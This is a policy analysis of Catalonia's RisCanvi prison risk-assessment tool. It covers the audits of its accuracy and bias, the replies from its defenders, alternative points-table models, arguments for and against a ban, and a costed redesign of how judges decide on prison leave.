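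Dribia Data Research received 220,672 assessments of 44,605 prisoners, made between 2010 and 2021, and records of what happened inside the prisons. For reoffending, it had a much smaller file on people released in 2015. The auditors rebuilt RisCanvi's ten formulas, one for each of the five outcomes on each of the two scales. Most of the rebuilt formulas matched the recorded levels in more than 99% of cases, but the one for self-harm on the complete scale differed in 8%. The auditors then compared the levels with later events.

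In an evaluation, RisCanvi ranked people about as well as COMPAS or OASys, the tool used in England and Wales. On the complete scale, it ranked a person who harmed themselves above one who did not 80% of the time, and a violent reoffender above a non-reoffender 68% of the time. For breach of sentence, the figure was only 64% on the complete scale and 57% on the screening scale, where chance would give 50%. The claim that RisCanvi is comparable to international tools is therefore least true for breach, the outcome that matters most when a sentence adjustment judge decides on leave.

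The auditors reported no serious discriminatory bias in the complete version of RisCanvi, but they counted a gap as discriminatory only if it disadvantaged women, foreigners or people under 30. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool wrongly rated foreigners as high risk for general reoffending at 0.56 times the rate for Spaniards, a large gap to the disadvantage of Spaniards. The audit can therefore support claims both that RisCanvi does not discriminate against foreigners and that its errors differ sharply by nationality.

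They also found that the software was fragile. It had no technical documentation, its weights and cut-offs were written directly into the database code, and any change depended on one consultant at an outside supplier. They recommended creating a maintenance team, publishing the code, giving researchers anonymised data, and automatically reporting on accuracy and bias at least every six months.

Eticas interviewed prisoners and people who work inside and outside the prison system, and compared their answers with public data on about 3,600 people released in 2015. According to Desmarais, this was the only public file available. Eticas concluded that RisCanvi was neither reliable nor fair, that professionals did not fully understand it, that prisoners did not know about it, and that the links between risk factors and risk levels were arbitrary. It also found that the tool did not meet the AI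 Act's requirements for transparency and oversight.

The Eticas audit's interviews are stronger than its statistics, and they agree with what Alemán Aróstegui heard from prison staff. Dribia Data Research noticed that 855 of the 3,562 people in what appears to be the same file had every risk factor marked as absent, which looks like missing data. Any correlation calculated without removing them would be unreliable. Eticas also inferred that RisCanvi runs with minimal human intervention from the fact that staff change fewer than 5% of results. But staff choose the answers to all 43 items, and how rarely they change the final result doesn't show how carefully they chose those answers.

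The first audit was not fully independent, since its technical sheet lists three members of the prison service as part of the team, including Jordi Camps, head of the rehabilitation service. But the team had the data, and it published results that embarrassed its client, including that the breach scale identified nobody. Its findings on the formula deserve more weight than those of Eticas, although Eticas asked better questions about how people use the result.

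### What the tool's defenders replied

Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led RisCanvi's design, told Desmarais that the tool does its job because it reduces mistakes about whom to release and helps professionals work together. He objected that Eticas had used data from 2015 and that the algorithm has changed substantially since, because in 2016 it began to distinguish between types of reoffending. He is only partly right about the change because, according to Dribia Data Research, the 2010 version already had separate formulas for four of the five outcomes, and the weights for violent reoffending are still the original ones.

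He also pointed out that the people in charge can adjust the cut-offs so that prisons release more or fewer people. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the mathematics for every false alarm, but it also means that someone has to be accountable for the cut-offs.

In its reply to Ara, the government said that the audit it had commissioned had found a "robust predictive capacity", but left out the audit's advice to replace the model or at least review the cut-offs.

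The computer scientist Carlos Castillo, who took part in the Catalan experiment on model estimates, offers a more independent defence of RisCanvi. He writes that it is about as accurate as human experts, tends to be more lenient, and helps make decisions consistent, but lacks safeguards the AI Act requires. If he is right about leniency, removing the tool could leave some prisoners worse off.

### The update that Catalonia promised

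In February 2025 the Catalan justice department told Ara that it was working on a new calibration of RisCanvi and expected to have it running that year. By early December 2026 there was no clear public sign that it was in use. In its 2026 budget plans, the Generalitat de Catalunya mentions RisCanvi only in targets for how many prisoners should have a valid assessment, and sets no target for accuracy. The target for prisoners with a settled classification is 80%, below the 82.3% that prisons reached in 2024.

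Andrés Pueyo and David Férez-Mangas found that 79% of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid risk assessment at the time, according to Ara. A better formula would not have helped in those cases. For the rest, the two researchers wanted the government to revise the risk factors as well as the cut-offs, so changing only the cut-offs would fall short of what even the tool's designers proposed.

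Whether a modern algorithm would be worth adopting depends on the outcome being predicted. Camps told AlgorithmWatch that the administration had once looked into machine learning and found no significant improvement. Dribia Data Research later trained a model that combines many decision trees, using all 43 items, and tested it on a fifth of the data.

| Outcome, complete scale | Current formula | New model |
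|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 80% | 89% |
| Violence in prison | 75% | 80% |
| Breach of sentence | 57% | 74% |
| General reoffending | 62% | 69% |
| Violent reoffending | 71% | 73% |

The percentages show how often each version ranked someone with the outcome above someone without it. For violent reoffending, Camps's scepticism still looks reasonable. The big gain is for breach, but a prisoner who never goes out cannot breach, so a model trained on everyone may partly be learning whom the prison lets out. The auditors had 463,269 records of leaves and outings and could have used these to repeat the test only on prisoners who had the chance to breach. Each prisoner also has several assessments, and if some were in the training data and others in the test data, the test was easier than it would have been with prisoners who were not in the training data.

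### Points that progress can only lower

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built simpler models. They worked with researchers who study sentence enforcement to turn the legal definition of reoffending into a program. The program labelled about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019, 17 times the data used to build the current RisCanvi. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on people released in 2019, which is closer to real use than splitting the data at random.

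Their models are points tables with whole-number weights, none of them negative. A prisoner is high risk if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ cut-off,

where each x describes an unfavourable circumstance. Because no weight is below zero, a prisoner who solves a problem can never end up with a higher score. A judge could check the sum on paper. The models were also more accurate than the current tool and had smaller gaps in error rates between groups.

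Usually, many such tables are almost equally accurate, but they can disagree about the same person. Two tables that are each wrong about 30 people in 100 could disagree about up to 60 of the 100. A prisoner's level would then depend on which table the administration chose. Singh and Castillo found much less disagreement than that, and they propose resolving the remaining conflicts by giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the equally good tables produces.

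Reporting the lowest level that any table gives would give the prisoner the benefit of the doubt, and a "high" would mean that all the tables agreed. It would also miss some people who reoffend. Adding another table can only lower levels, so somebody must decide how many tables to use, which is a policy choice much like setting a cut-off. Judges would have better grounds for following a high level, but might also become less willing to question one. The models predict a return to prison within five years of release, so judges would still have to guess the risk over a short period, such as the next weekend.

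### Repair, suspension or a ban

Regular checks have little value if nobody acts on the results. Spain's prisons still use a leave table from the 1990s, and the Dutch probation service kept using OxRec for seven months after the inspectorate warned it of faults. It would help to set a rule in advance, for example that staff must stop using a tool whose calculations do not match its published formula, and must tell the courts which reports are affected. But suspending a tool leaves officers and judges to forecast without help, and most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than a well-maintained algorithm.

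In *Automating Injustice* (2021), Fair Trials, which campaigns for defendants' rights, calls for a legal ban on predictive and risk assessment systems in policing and criminal justice, and argues that no safeguards short of a ban would be enough. Its main argument is that such systems undermine the presumption of innocence. In the United States, 27 scholars declared in 2019 that the technical problems of pretrial tools "cannot be resolved", as Garrett and Monahan report, but other researchers strongly disputed this.

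The presumption of innocence is a stronger argument against using algorithms to assess suspects than against using them to assess convicted prisoners who ask for leave. The prisoner's guilt for the past offence is settled, and the law requires somebody to consider the risk of a new one. Banning the algorithms would leave that forecast to the judge, the board and the prosecutor, whose errors are harder to measure than an algorithm's.

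The likely effect of a ban depends on the tool. In Utah, judges who saw a score were less likely to demand cash bail when release was recommended, so a ban there would probably make bail stricter. Spain's leave table gives few low-risk results, and courts cite it mainly to refuse leave. Abolishing it could well lead to more leave, and little accuracy would be lost, since nobody has shown that the table predicts breaches. The case for banning a tool like that is much stronger than the case for banning RisCanvi.

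### One leave decision, redesigned

A hypothetical Catalan prisoner has old convictions for robbery. RisCanvi rates the risk of violent reoffending as high, and the team proposes three days' leave.

1. The program prints a sheet with the answers, points, score and cut-off. It names the outcome and gives the rate at that level. On the 2014 figures, it would say that 26 in 100 people at the high level returned to prison for a violent offence within about three and a half years.
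2. The team adds that it considers the level too high, because most of the points come from robberies committed 15 years ago.
3. The prisoner reads the sheet with an educator and notices that it still counts a drug problem. Staff check the clean tests and correct the answer. The level stays high.
4. The court gives the judge the file without the sheet or the prosecutor's opinion. The judge notes a provisional decision to grant leave, because the prisoner has returned safely from six outings.
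5. The judge then opens both documents and asks the team where the prisoner will stay, since the prosecutor fears contact with former accomplices.
6. The ruling grants the leave and explains why the outings and the address outweigh the high level. A refusal would have to explain why they do not.

The times below are assumptions, not measurements. They count only minutes added to the present procedure, for a judge who already reads the file.

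| Step | Staff minutes | Judge minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Check the printed sheet | 5 | 0 |
| Accept or reject the level, with a reason | 10 | 0 |
| Go through the sheet with the prisoner | 15 | 0 |
| Record a provisional decision | 0 | 5 |
| Compare it with the score and ask or answer a question | 5 | 10 |
| Write specific reasons | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 35 | 30 |

The caseload would be about 4,000 full reviews a year, if each prisoner gets one and later leaves follow a shorter procedure. Catalonia had 9,583 prisoners in September 2026, according to Castaño (2026), *El número de presos en Catalunya crece casi un 25%*. The Generalitat de Catalunya expects a quarter to be in the open regime. If another fifth are awaiting trial or classification, which is a guess, about 5,270 remain. The Generalitat expects 60% of prisoners in the ordinary regime to get a favourable proposal for leave, or roughly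 3,200 people. Adding 800 complaints against refusals, another guess, gives the total of 4,000.

At that volume, the redesign would take about 2,330 hours of staff time and 2,000 hours of judges' time a year. Assuming a 1,600-hour working year, all of Catalonia would need about one and a half more staff and one and a quarter more judges. If judges do not read the files now, and reading each one takes half an hour, the courts would need another one and a quarter judges. That additional time would go to the review that judges are already legally expected to do.

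Catalan boards made 38,743 leave decisions in 2023, and the number is now about 46,000 a year if it has grown with the prison population. Applying the full procedure to every leave, with the same time per decision, would require about 17 staff and 14 judges, mostly to re-examine people who had returned from their last leave without incident.

Prisons may struggle to find even the smaller amount of staff time. The trade union CCOO complains, in *Reunió Comissió de Seguiment de l'Acord 08/07/2026* (2026), that the prison population has risen by 15% in three years while the number of treatment staff has not, and that prisons are slow to replace absent staff. Validators already skip the team meeting for lack of time. If prisons don't add people to cover the extra 35 minutes, staff will probably copy the explanation from the previous report.

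Courts could test the procedure by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of the 4,000 cases in the first year. With 2,000 decisions in each group, they could detect a difference of about four percentage points in how often judges grant leave. They could also check whether judges had become better at noticing errors by giving them closed files with errors planted in them. They could not tell whether leave had become safer, because at the usual Spanish rate fewer than ten of 2,000 leaves would end with a prisoner failing to return.
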